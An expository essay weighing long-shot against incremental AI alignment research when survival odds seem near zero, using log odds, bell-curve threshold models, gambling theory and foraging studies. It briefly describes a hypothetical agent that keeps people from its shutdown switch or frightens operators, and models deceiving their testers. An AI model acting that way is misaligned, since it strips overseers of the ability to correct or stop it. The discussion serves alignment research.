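# High-variance research bets when the chance of alignment success looks near zero

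## The question and the people who ask it

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Some of the people who do this work think that it will almost certainly fail and that the failure will kill everyone, but they still have to choose which project to work on.

Suppose a researcher thinks humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. They could pursue a long shot, usually in basic theory, that will probably fail but would solve a central part of alignment if it worked. Or they could do incremental work, which fairly reliably improves the chance of success by a small factor. As an invented example, suppose the incremental project would double humanity's chance from 0.1% to 0.2%, while the long shot has a 1% chance of working and would raise humanity's chance to 30% if it did. The long shot is then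 the better choice, because it raises the overall chance to about 0.4%. But if the long shot has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, it raises the overall chance to only about 0.13%, and the incremental project is better. Nobody can measure these inputs, and a researcher could easily misjudge a theory's chance of working by a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the choice in this example.

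Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argued that people in this position should keep improving the odds in small ways, which he called "dignity". Others have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same premise, arguing that people should gamble if failure is the default.

### Alignment and agent foundations

An automated training process, rather than an engineer, sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a modern AI system behaves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give a system a particular goal. Developers train the system, look at what it does, and train it again. This tells them little about how the system will act in situations unlike its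 training, and even less if the system can work out what its testers want to see.

Agent foundations, or agent theory for short, is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and abstractions are. Its practitioners intend it to support alignment later. An agent here is anything that picks its actions to bring about some outcome.

One question from the field is whether anyone can write down a goal that leaves a capable agent willing to accept shutdown. Suppose an agent scores every outcome and picks the action with the highest expected score. If continuing to run scores 10 and shutdown scores 0, the agent does better by keeping people away from the switch. If shutdown scores 12 instead, the agent does better by provoking a shutdown, perhaps by frightening its operators. If both score 10, the agent is indifferent between them, so it has no reason to keep the switch working or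 to put one in any new AI system it builds.

The puzzle does not depend on how the agent was built. This makes it attractive, because an answer might apply to systems that do not exist yet, but it is also part of why the work is a long shot. There may be no answer, or there may be one that holds for idealised agents but that nobody knows how to train into a network's weights.

### How the near-zero estimates became public

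People at MIRI were pessimistic long before they became notorious for it. In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that Nate Soares, who later ran the institute, put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at only 5%. His estimate rose into double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where some of the key people in AI struck him as cooperative and well informed. It fell again when the politics got worse and he decided that those people understood the problem less well than he had thought.

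In September 2021 Yudkowsky held an online chat about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all mental work. The invited participants typed anonymously, and MIRI published the transcript that November. One of them asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were its dictator. He answered that he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought the remaining option was to prepare for a "miracle", meaning a positive model violation, a fact that makes the problem easier than one's model implied.

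He thought the main obstacle was technical. Even if a handful of leading projects cooperated, some other group would build AGI between three months and two years after them. To stop that group, the leaders would need a very powerful aligned system, and he did not believe anyone could align such a system in the time available.

That chat already contains both sides of the later argument. Yudkowsky suggested "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", meaning the course of events a person considers most likely, because people who have prepared well can make more of a miracle if one comes. But he also made a case for long shots. He complained that alignment researchers like projects that they know will succeed and end in a publishable paper, a habit that in his view excludes all real research from the start. He thought the foundational ideas of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher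 formerly at OpenAI, were all wrong, but still wished for ten more people like Christiano because then something might go right.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky set out the gloomy view in a post on the web forum LessWrong. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard. In his view, MIRI had failed but at least knew it, and Christiano's schemes were too complicated to work in real life before somebody destroyed the world. He thought that Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, might at best enable someone to warn that a model was possibly planning to deceive its operators. Managers would then ask what to do about it, hear that nobody knew, and carry on. Yudkowsky proposed that people instead aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he defined as an increase in the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival.

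The April 1 date of Yudkowsky's post caused confusion about whether it was serious. Its title announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, and at the end an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, or rather that it is a preview of what he might need to say later if matters got desperate enough. He wrote the exchange to give a way out to readers who would rather not believe the rest.

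A colleague at MIRI later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, that only the title and that last reply were jokes. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view in his usual loose style, and "0%" meant a very small number. The talk of a preview was also part of the joke, since he already believed that things were this bad.

The colleague also said that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in its decisions, thought humanity's chance was very low, but that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity. The staff also disagreed about the odds. In a survey about a year earlier, only five MIRI researchers replied, and they put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five therefore gave humanity roughly a one-in-three chance, even though MIRI is known for its pessimism. MIRI has since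 turned much of its effort to arguing for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

### How low the published estimates go

Soares put the chance of ruin from AGI "in our lifetimes" above 90%. He reasoned that a lot of separate things have to go right. A leading developer needs a workable plan and the time to carry it out, researchers have to solve the technical problem, and the developer's managers have to be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. (He conceded that these are correlated, so that nobody should simply multiply their probabilities together.)

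*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures for other well-known people, drawn partly from Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. It lists Yudkowsky at above 95%, Christiano at 46%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at below 0.01%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% is the only figure on the list that equates to a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A figure of "above 90%" could mean a chance of success close to 10%, about a hundred times higher.

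Most AI researchers don't think catastrophe is nearly certain. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, describe a risk of about 10% as the view of many experts, and the newest large survey found a similar figure. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has polled authors from leading AI conferences and journals. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, says the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 median as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The middle half of the newer answers ranged from 1% to 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, so respondents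 disagreed considerably.

The survey has weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses, and about one in ten people replied. The researchers suspect that staff at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues that supplied the names. AI has also progressed quickly in the nearly two years since people responded.

Self-selected groups tend to give higher estimates of the risk. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate beforehand was between 40% and 60%. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit for leaders in existential-risk work gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The highest answer was 95%, which still leaves a 5% chance of avoiding both outcomes.

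More figures came out in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% over the same period did not seem unreasonable and that nobody knows how to estimate the chance (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

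*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records much higher estimates from two researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

In October, an interviewer asked Soares whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, and he agreed that there was (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). This is consistent with his earlier figure of more than 90%, which covered a lifetime rather than a decade. Averaging the figures in this section would be meaningless because they cover different outcomes and periods. Some are about extinction, while others also count a permanent loss of power. Some run for three years, some run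 to 2100, and some have no end date.

The question is therefore what a pessimist should work on if the chance of success is close to zero. Whether such a low estimate is justified is a separate question. A reader who agrees with the median respondent that there is a 90% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe can still check whether the pessimist's reasoning holds.

The comparison depends heavily on how low the estimate is, though, and "near zero" is too vague to settle it. If the two invented projects start from a 10% chance of success, the most that Soares's figure allows, instead of 0.1%, the incremental project adds ten percentage points, assuming it still doubles the chance. The long shot, with its 1% chance of raising the figure to 30%, adds an expected 0.2 points. That makes it worth a fiftieth as much as the incremental project, when at 0.1% it was worth three times as much.

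## Measuring progress in log odds of survival

Yudkowsky measures dignity in log odds rather than percentage points, so doubling a 10% chance of success scores 1.2 bits and doubling a 0.1% chance scores almost as much, 1.0 bits.

### Odds, log odds and bits

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20% chance of success means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4, which a bookmaker would quote as 4:1 against. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds. If the logarithm has base 2, the unit is the bit, and every doubling of the odds adds one bit. For a chance of success *p*, the log odds *L* are

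$$L = \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even chance has odds of 1 and so sits at zero bits. Anything less likely has negative log odds. Solving for *p* gives the logistic formula, which turns log odds back into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-L}}$$

On a graph this is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Yudkowsky calls it the logistic success curve.

Bits are a common unit for the strength of evidence. In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a belief of +2 bits means odds of 4:1, or a probability of 80%. Bits are convenient because the strengths of independent pieces of evidence can be added. If a person starts at 50% and finds five independent pieces of evidence, each favouring the hypothesis by 2:1, they end at +5 bits, which is 32:1 or 97%. Each piece adds one bit, but the first raises the probability by 17 percentage points and the last by only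 3.

A little calculus shows how much probability a small gain in log odds buys. With natural logarithms, the log odds are ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*). As *p* changes, this quantity changes at the rate 1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Turning the fraction upside down gives the rate at which probability rises with log odds, and measuring in bits brings in a factor of ln 2:

$$\frac{dp}{dL} = (\ln 2)\,p(1-p) \approx 0.69\,p(1-p)$$

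The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25. When *p* is near zero, the product is almost equal to *p*. A tenth of a bit therefore adds 1.7 percentage points to a 50% chance, but only 0.007 points to a 0.1% chance. This approximation is too inaccurate for a whole bit, so the table below uses the exact formula.

| Starting chance | Log odds (bits) | Percentage points gained from one more bit |
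|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | −19.9 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | −10.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.6 | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.2 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 16.7 |
| 90% | +3.2 | 4.7 |
| 99% | +6.6 | 0.5 |

### The drone company

Yudkowsky applied the logistic curve to projects' chances of success in a 2017 dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber has invested in a company that raised a hundred million dollars to build drones that will buy and sell goods in poor countries. She discusses it with Coral, a computer security expert. The company's head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security after a prototype works. When Amber worries that somebody might trick the drones into giving away money, he answers that of course the company won't program them to do that. Coral concludes that he cannot lead a project to build a secure system, and that an adviser with little authority could not make up for that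 failing.

Amber pleads that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would still be worth a great deal. Coral replies that hard work on a project like this multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. Suppose the odds start at 1,000,000:1 against, and tactful coaching makes Topaz five times as likely to succeed. The odds are then 200,000:1 against. That is a gain of about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5), but only 0.0004 percentage points. Reaching Amber's 10% from the starting odds would take almost 17 bits, or more than seven rounds of equally effective coaching.

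Coral would feel differently about a project whose fundamentals implied a 15% chance of success, and would look for ways to raise it to 30% or 80%. Going from 15% to 30% takes only 1.3 bits, a little over half of what the coaching gained, and adds 15 percentage points. Going from 15% to 80% takes 4.5 bits.

Damage near the bottom of the curve is just as hard to see. Coral warns that a competitor might frighten Topaz into rushing and cut his chance by a factor of ten, "from 0.0% to 0.0%". That would lose 3.3 bits, more than the coaching gained.

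In the dialogue, Coral uses this argument to support triage, telling Amber to give up on what can't be salvaged and perhaps to back another drone company with a better leader. Five years later, Yudkowsky used the same curve to encourage people to keep going. The two positions are compatible because Amber can invest elsewhere, while people who want humanity to survive have no such alternative.

Coral says only that a logistic curve "often" describes success and offers no data. The idea is reasonable where success needs several separate things to go right, because a project that doubles the chance of one of them roughly doubles the chance of overall success. A model in which research has to reach some threshold of quality can also produce a similar curve. The logistic curve is a less natural fit for a discovery that would remove most of the obstacles at once, which is what people hope for from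 a long shot.

### What dignity points count

By the definition in Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%" earns one bit of dignity. When the chance is that low, doubling it practically doubles the odds. At higher probabilities, doubling the chance raises the odds by more, so going from 40% to 80% multiplies them by six.

The unit makes progress visible where every probability rounds to zero. Suppose that Olah's research makes it slightly more likely that somebody will detect a dangerous system and that a company will act on the warning. A person who rounds to the nearest percentage point sees 0% with the research and 0% without it, and may conclude that it was pointless. In bits the two situations differ. (Yudkowsky also meant this to help people stay motivated, which is a separate matter from whether the arithmetic is sound.)

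A second reason to count bits is that they can accumulate. Starting from 0.1%, ten independent projects worth one bit each would bring humanity to a 51% chance of survival. The first project would add 0.1 percentage points and the last would add 17. But the order is arbitrary, and removing any one of the ten would lower the chance to 34%. A project that looks worthless alone can therefore matter a lot if enough other people also succeed.

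Yudkowsky accepted that enough bits would mean survival, but told his readers not to get their hopes up. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, then more bad news, and then death. Three bits would raise a 0.1% chance to only 0.8%.

His estimate of humanity's chances should already include the work he expects people to do. The bits a project adds are therefore the difference in log odds between his estimate for the world with the project and his estimate for the world without it. Nobody can observe the world without the project. Projects can also overlap, so two teams that find the same one-bit result don't add two bits between them.

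Christiano, whose own research Yudkowsky had written off in that post, disagreed with most of its empirical claims but liked the measure. He thought that people with very different views of the problem could more easily agree on how many bits a piece of work was worth. In his example, he puts the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. Researchers then find a practical way to make sense of what an AI system knows about the world, and the result suggests that other big theoretical problems are easier than they looked. Christiano's estimate of the risk might fall to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%. Christiano's drop is ten times as large in percentage points, but in log odds of survival the changes are 1.2 and 1.0 bits. Christiano concluded that he and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about how doomed humanity was to begin with, and much less about how much the work would help.

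Another commenter compared the situation to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 is worth about 3.3 bits, because it makes a random guess ten times as likely to work. Two people can agree on that even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks it has ten.

Everybody knows that a dial on the lock has ten digits, but alignment researchers have nothing comparable to count. A third commenter remarked that nobody seemed to have an argument about the chance of success that was rigorous enough to be worth doing maths on. Christiano's example has the same limitation, since he made up Yudkowsky's reaction to the discovery. A real pessimist might say that the discovery solved an unimportant part of the problem and was worth a tenth of a bit.

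### Two ways to score a gamble

The definition of dignity is clear enough when a project's effect is known, but ambiguous when the effect is uncertain. The choice between long shots and incremental work depends on how one resolves that ambiguity.

Suppose humanity's chance of survival is again 0.1%. Option A is certain to double it, like the incremental project in the earlier example. Option B has a 1% chance of raising it to 50% and otherwise does nothing. The chance of survival is 0.2% with A and about 0.6% with B.

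The researcher could turn this into bits in two ways. One is to work out the bits gained in each possible outcome and then average them. Option B gains ten bits if it works and none if it doesn't, so its average is 0.1 bits, against 1.0 for A. The other is to work out the overall chance first and then convert the result into bits. Option B raises that chance from 0.1% to 0.6%, a gain of 2.6 bits, which puts it ahead of A.

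| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of survival | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Average of the bits gained in each outcome | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Bits gained by the overall chance | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Judged by overall chance, B is the better option if it has more than a 0.2% chance of working, but a researcher who averages bits would require more than 10%. Most long shots probably fall between those figures or below both. Even if B could raise humanity's chance to 99% instead of 50%, its average would still be below 0.2 bits.

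A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that averaging bits makes the score depend on when people learn the result of a gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides whether humanity's chance of survival is 0.1% or 1%. Before anybody looks at the coin, the overall chance is 0.55%, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But the average of the log odds for 0.1% and 1% is the log odds of about 0.32%, which is worse than a flat 0.5%. Someone who scored the situation this way would give something up to avoid looking at the coin, because looking would lower the score by 0.8 bits on average, even though it has no effect on whether anyone survives. The commenter noted that this breaks John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational choice under risk, under which only the overall chances of the final outcomes matter.

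The bias also changes direction at 50%, from against gambles below that point to in favour of them above it. For example, a coin toss between a 90% and a 99.9% chance of survival gives an overall chance of about 95%, which is worse than a sure 96%. Yet the toss averages 6.6 bits, against 4.6 for the sure 96%. A good measure of progress towards survival shouldn't give a higher score to the option with the lower chance of survival.

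### Which one Yudkowsky meant

The wording of the definition favours reading it as the overall chance of survival, since "humanity's log odds of survival" is a single number. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish took Yudkowsky to be claiming that maximising that number is the right thing to do, and objected only to the mindset. A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI described dignity as a reframing of the goal of making survival as likely as possible. On this reading, the logarithm doesn't change how projects rank, because log odds rise whenever the probability rises.

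Yudkowsky himself replied to the commenter that people should play for absolute probabilities over the long term. Over the short term, he wrote, they should pursue improvements in log odds that can stack, at least until they are out of the curve's "basement". He compared this to a gambler who stakes a fraction of the bankroll at a time because more bets are coming, and who wouldn't take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the bankroll and a 49% chance of bankruptcy.

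*The Kelly Criterion* illustrates the well-known mathematics behind this comparison with a gambler who has 100 dollars and can bet at even money on 300 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Staking one dollar a toss should earn about 60 dollars. Staking everything on every toss gives the highest average winnings, but the first tails ruins the gambler. The classic answer is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which here means staking a fifth of the gambler's current money on each toss. A typical run then ends with about 42,000 dollars.

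The gambler's bad bet can end in bankruptcy, but if option B fails, humanity still has its 0.1% chance and the researcher has lost only the bit that A would have added. That bit could be valuable if many rounds remain. Suppose a field can repeat either option, each round of A adds a full bit, and one success with B brings the chance to 50%, with further successes adding nothing. After four rounds B is still ahead, with 2.1% against 1.6%. After five rounds A leads with 3.1% against 2.5%, and after ten it leads with 51% against 4.9%.

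So Yudkowsky's short-term rule can be good advice if gains accumulate and there is time for enough of them. Both conditions are hard to meet. If, as he forecast, a handful of projects contribute a few bits, the field would get around three or four rounds, and B is still the better choice at that point on these invented numbers. He also said that the gambler's strategy assumes no later opportunities for a large lump-sum gain, and a successful long shot would be such a gain.

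*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* questions whether repetition is a justification at all. It argues that the best reasons for the gambler's rule assume that money has logarithmic value, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same. That assumption is plausible for money but seems wrong for the chance of survival, because going from 0.1% to 0.2% saves humanity in one extra case out of a thousand, and so does going from 50.0% to 50.1%. Repetition can still favour A, but it does so by producing a higher final chance of survival, which a researcher can calculate directly without averaging bits.

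Measuring dignity as the log odds of overall survival therefore doesn't penalize long shots, although averaging bits over the outcomes does. Yudkowsky's stronger objection to desperate schemes is that they are far less likely to work than their inventors believe. That is a dispute about the 1% in option B, and if the figure is ten times too high, A is the better choice by either method.

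## Why variance helps when failure is the default

The usual argument for high-variance research bets assumes that humanity survives only if alignment research makes enough progress before somebody builds superintelligence. Under this assumption, progress that falls just short of the required level is worth nothing, and progress beyond it adds nothing.

Nobody knows how much progress researchers will make, so the model treats the total as a random quantity that follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The curve has an average, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the possible totals spread around that average. About two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of it. If success requires a total of *T*, the chance of success is

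$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - T}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations from its average. Researchers can raise this chance by raising the average, which is what incremental work does. If the average is below the threshold, they can also raise it by widening the spread, because more of the curve then reaches past *T*.

If the average is three standard deviations short, the chance of success is 0.135%, or about 1 in 740, which is close to the 1 in 1,000 in the earlier examples. The table shows how that chance changes when the average or the spread changes, with distances in units of the original standard deviation.

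| Average progress | Standard deviation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 below the threshold | 1 | 0.135% |
| 2.5 below | 1 | 0.62% |
| 3 below | 2 | 6.7% |
| 3.5 below | 2 | 4.0% |
| 1 above | 1 | 84% |
| 1 above | 2 | 69% |

Raising the average by half a standard deviation makes success nearly five times as likely, but doubling the spread makes it about fifty times as likely. Even if the riskier research also lowers the average by half a standard deviation, success is about thirty times as likely as before. The average would have to fall by three standard deviations to cancel the gain. When success is already likely, as in the last two rows, doubling the spread makes it less likely.

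A little calculus gives the exchange rate between spread and average. Let *d* be the shortfall in standard deviations, (*T* − μ)/σ, and let φ(*d*) be the height of the bell curve at that point. Then

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\varphi(d)}{\sigma}, \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial \sigma} = d\,\frac{\varphi(d)}{\sigma}$$

so a small increase in the spread is worth *d* times as much as an equal increase in the average. At a 0.135% chance of success it is worth three times as much. At 10% it is worth only 1.3 times as much, at 16% the two are equal, and at 50% extra spread is worth nothing. The case for variance is therefore much stronger for someone who believes in a 1 in 1,000 chance than for someone who believes in a 1 in 10 chance, though both might call themselves doomers.

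The fiftyfold gain assumes that bolder projects widen all of the uncertainty, but part of it is about how hard alignment is, which researchers can't change by choosing different projects. If that part accounts for half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), doubling only the spread of research results raises the chance to 2.9%, not 6.7%. The figures also come from the far edge of a bell curve, where nobody has data. Someone who is 99.9% sure that alignment is impossible, and thinks it will otherwise be easy, also gives humanity a 0.1% chance, but bolder research would not improve that chance.

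### Why the effect reverses at 50%

Suppose average progress is three standard deviations short of what success requires, and a coin toss will move it up or down by one. Heads raises the chance of success from 0.135% to 2.3%, and tails lowers it to 0.003%. With the toss, the overall chance is 1.1%, about eight times the original, because the original chance was so low that tails could reduce it only slightly.

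If the starting point is one standard deviation above the threshold, heads raises the chance of success from 84% to 98%, but tails lowers it to 50%. The average is 74%, so the toss lowers the chance by ten percentage points. If the starting point is at the threshold, the gain and the loss cancel, and the chance stays at 50%.

The shape of the success curve explains the change. The curve bends upwards below 50%, where each step of progress adds more probability than the last, and downwards above 50%, where each step adds less. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a function over a gamble is higher than its value at the average outcome if the curve bends upwards, and lower if it bends downwards. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, state the rule for foraging animals, which should prefer variable rewards if returns accelerate and steady ones if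 returns diminish.

### What one contributor can add

The table is calculated as if one person could choose the spread of outcomes for the whole field. A single researcher or small group has far less influence than that, and small contributions do little to raise the chance of success.

Suppose a group's work adds nothing to average progress but has a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of the field's. If its results are independent of everyone else's, the variances add, and the total standard deviation rises to the square root of 1.01, or about 1.005. The chance of success rises only from 0.135% to 0.142%. If the group instead reliably raises average progress by 0.1, the chance rises to 0.187%, a gain nearly eight times as large.

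The group's extra variance helps humanity's chance of survival about as much as 0.015 deviations of average progress would. If the group gives up more average progress than that to make its work riskier, it lowers that chance. The tradeoff is worse for a group a tenth of the size, because the benefit of independent variance shrinks with the square of the contribution, to a hundredth, while the benefit of a shift in the average shrinks only to about a tenth.

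This result depends on the group's contribution being independent of everyone else's. If the group's work succeeds in the same circumstances as the rest of the field's, the standard deviations add to 1.1 and the chance of success rises to 0.32%, which is higher than with the reliable group. Diversification normally protects people against risk, but in a field this far behind it lowers the chance of success.

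The result also depends on the bell curve. A group's project might do nothing 899 times out of 900 and otherwise move total progress forward by three standard deviations. Its standard deviation is again 0.1, but the chance of success rises to 0.190%, slightly more than with the reliable group. When the jump happens, it brings the field's average up to the threshold and gives humanity an even chance.

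So a small contributor with an independent project should care about the chance of a jump large enough to close most of the gap. Variance is a poor proxy for that chance, because plenty of research has uncertain results but could never solve a central part of alignment. In this model, such research is just less dependable incremental work. The hypothetical long shot at the start, with its 1% chance of raising humanity's prospects from 0.1% to 30%, is different because its success would be a jump of about two and a half standard deviations.

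### Desperate passes and desperate companies

The idea reached alignment forums mainly through sport and business. Soon after Yudkowsky's "dignity" post, a LessWrong user who had written a post about American football explained in the comments that they had also been thinking about alignment. They thought that a team 30 points down has to throw some deep passes, and that a civilisation with about ten years left has to take similar risks. One reader replied that the coach might sensibly rest the best players instead, because a comeback has perhaps a one in a million chance and there are other matches to play. The user agreed about ordinary matches but made an exception for the end of the world, because there would be no later match to save strength for.

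*Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) works out when a trailing team should take such risks. It uses the threshold model, with the opponent's score as the threshold, so the uncertainty in both scores counts towards the spread. In its football example, a team can run for 3 yards with a 90% chance of success, throw a short pass for 10 yards with a 25% chance, or throw a "Hail Mary" (a long, desperate pass) for 50 yards with a 2% chance. On average, the run gains 2.7 yards, the short pass 2.5 and the Hail Mary only 1.

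Suppose a football team needs 50 yards in five plays. Five runs can't gain more than 15 yards. Five short passes are enough only if all of them succeed, which has about a 0.1% chance of happening. Five Hail Marys give the team a 9.6% chance, because one catch is enough. But if the team needs only 10 yards, running gives it a 92% chance, while five Hail Marys still give it 9.6%.

Skinner found that the bell-curve approximation worked poorly for the Hail Mary, because a team relying on a Hail Mary generally needs just one success. A theoretical breakthrough would also be all-or-nothing, which is another reason to estimate its probability directly rather than reason from its variance.

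His basketball example shows how little an ordinary change of tactics might achieve. A team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-pointers, against an opponent that makes 55% of its twos. If the team shoots only threes, its expected score falls by 10% and the variance of its score rises by 90%. The switch improves its chance of winning once it is behind by more than about 0.39 points for each remaining possession, or roughly 8 points with 20 possessions left. If it is 15 points down at that stage, switching to threes raises its chance of winning from 0.35% to 0.61% by his formula, which is less than double.

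A start-up is "default-dead" if, on its present course, it will run out of money before it breaks even. Conventional advice is that such a company should pursue high-variance strategies, while a "default-alive" company should avoid staking much of its value, even on bets that are good on average. A forum discussion that applied these terms to humanity retold a story in which the founder of FedEx took the young company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, which covered a $24,000 fuel bill and kept the company going for another week.

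The story is a bad guide to the odds because nobody tells the stories of founders who lost. Random's *Optimal Strategies*, part of an online probability course, proves that when even-money bets don't favour the player, no staking plan can give a better chance of reaching a target than the starting money divided by the target. For a player starting with $5,000 and aiming for $24,000, that limit is about 21%.

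### How to gamble if you must

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this kind of gambler in a classic book. Shepp (2009) describes him as someone the mafia will kill unless he repays a debt. Suppose he owes $80, has $10, and can make as many even-money bets as he likes, each with a 45% chance of winning.

Dubins and Savage proved that the gambler can't do better than "bold play", which means staking everything he has on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. With bold play, he needs three wins in a row to go from $10 to $20, $40 and finally $80, which has a 0.45³, or 9.1%, chance of happening. The opposite strategy is "timid play", in which he stakes $1 at a time. The chances in the table come from formulas in Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must*, and the table includes a game that favours the gambler for comparison.

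| Strategy | 45% chance of winning each bet | 55% chance of winning each bet |
|---|---|---|
| Timid play, $1 at a time | 1 in 1.5 million | 87% |
| $10 at a time | 5.6% | 23% |
| Bold play | 9.1% | 17% |

In the unfavourable game the gambler loses an average of ten cents for every dollar staked. With $1 bets he plays about 100 times on average before he is ruined, which gives the house plenty of opportunity to take his $10. With bold play he stakes only about $27 in total, on average, and so has an expected loss of $2.71. In the favourable game repeated play works for him instead, and small stakes are best. Random's course includes proofs of both results. (It also shows that bold play is only one of infinitely many equally good strategies in the unfavourable game.)

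When Yudkowsky advised building up small improvements, he compared alignment to a favourable game, in which a gambler has a 51% chance of winning each bet. Dubins and Savage's theorem doesn't contradict him, because it is about unfavourable games. It applies to alignment if each round of ordinary work leaves the field further behind on average, perhaps because AI systems become harder to align faster than researchers learn to align them.

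A deadline can make bold play necessary even in a favourable game. If the casino closes after three bets, the gambler with a 55% chance on each must stake everything every time, because he can't reach $80 with smaller stakes. His chance of success is then 17%, down from 87% with unlimited time. The target can also rise, as the debt would if it grew with inflation. Chen's *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* reports an earlier proof that bold play is still optimal in an unfavourable even-money game when the target rises this way.

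Limits on stakes make the gambler's position more like that of a small research group. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, studied a casino with unfavourable odds that caps each bet. If the cap is the target divided by a whole number, the gambler should still play as boldly as the cap allows. The indebted gambler's best chance is 5.6% with a $10 cap and 1 in 1.5 million with a $1 cap, so a person who can only make small bets gets hardly any of the benefit of boldness. Heath and colleagues also showed that for some other caps bold play is not necessarily best.

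### Hungry birds

Biologists use almost the same threshold model to explain how small birds feed in winter. A bird must store enough energy by dusk to survive the night. In a 1981 model by David Stephens, which Houston and Rosenström describe, the bird chooses between two food sources with the same average yield. It should choose the more variable source if it expects to fall short by dusk, and the steadier one if it expects to have enough.

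In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) tested this in 84 experiments with four juncos, which are small North American songbirds. One feeding station always gave the same number of millet seeds. The other gave either more or fewer, with equal probability and the same average. Each bird had 24 trials to learn what the stations offered, then made 25 free choices. Caraco counted a preference if the bird picked one station at least 18 times.

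He varied how long the birds went without food and how quickly he fed them afterwards. When they were getting more than they needed, they preferred the constant reward in 26 of 34 experiments and the variable one in two. When they were getting too little, they preferred the variable reward in 19 of 20 and the constant one in none. One underfed bird, offered either four seeds every time or an even chance of eight or none, chose the gamble all 25 times. When supply roughly matched need, the birds showed no preference in 16 of 30 experiments.

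The birds probably weren't calculating their chances when they made this reversal. An underfed bird still needed 602 seeds to keep its weight steady that day. At 60 seeds an hour for four and a half hours, it could expect 270, and even if every gamble had yielded double, it would have got only 540. So gambling couldn't have met the day's requirement, although a bird can presumably survive a night on less. The results fit a rule of thumb, such as "take chances when food is scarce", at least as well as they fit an estimate of the odds.

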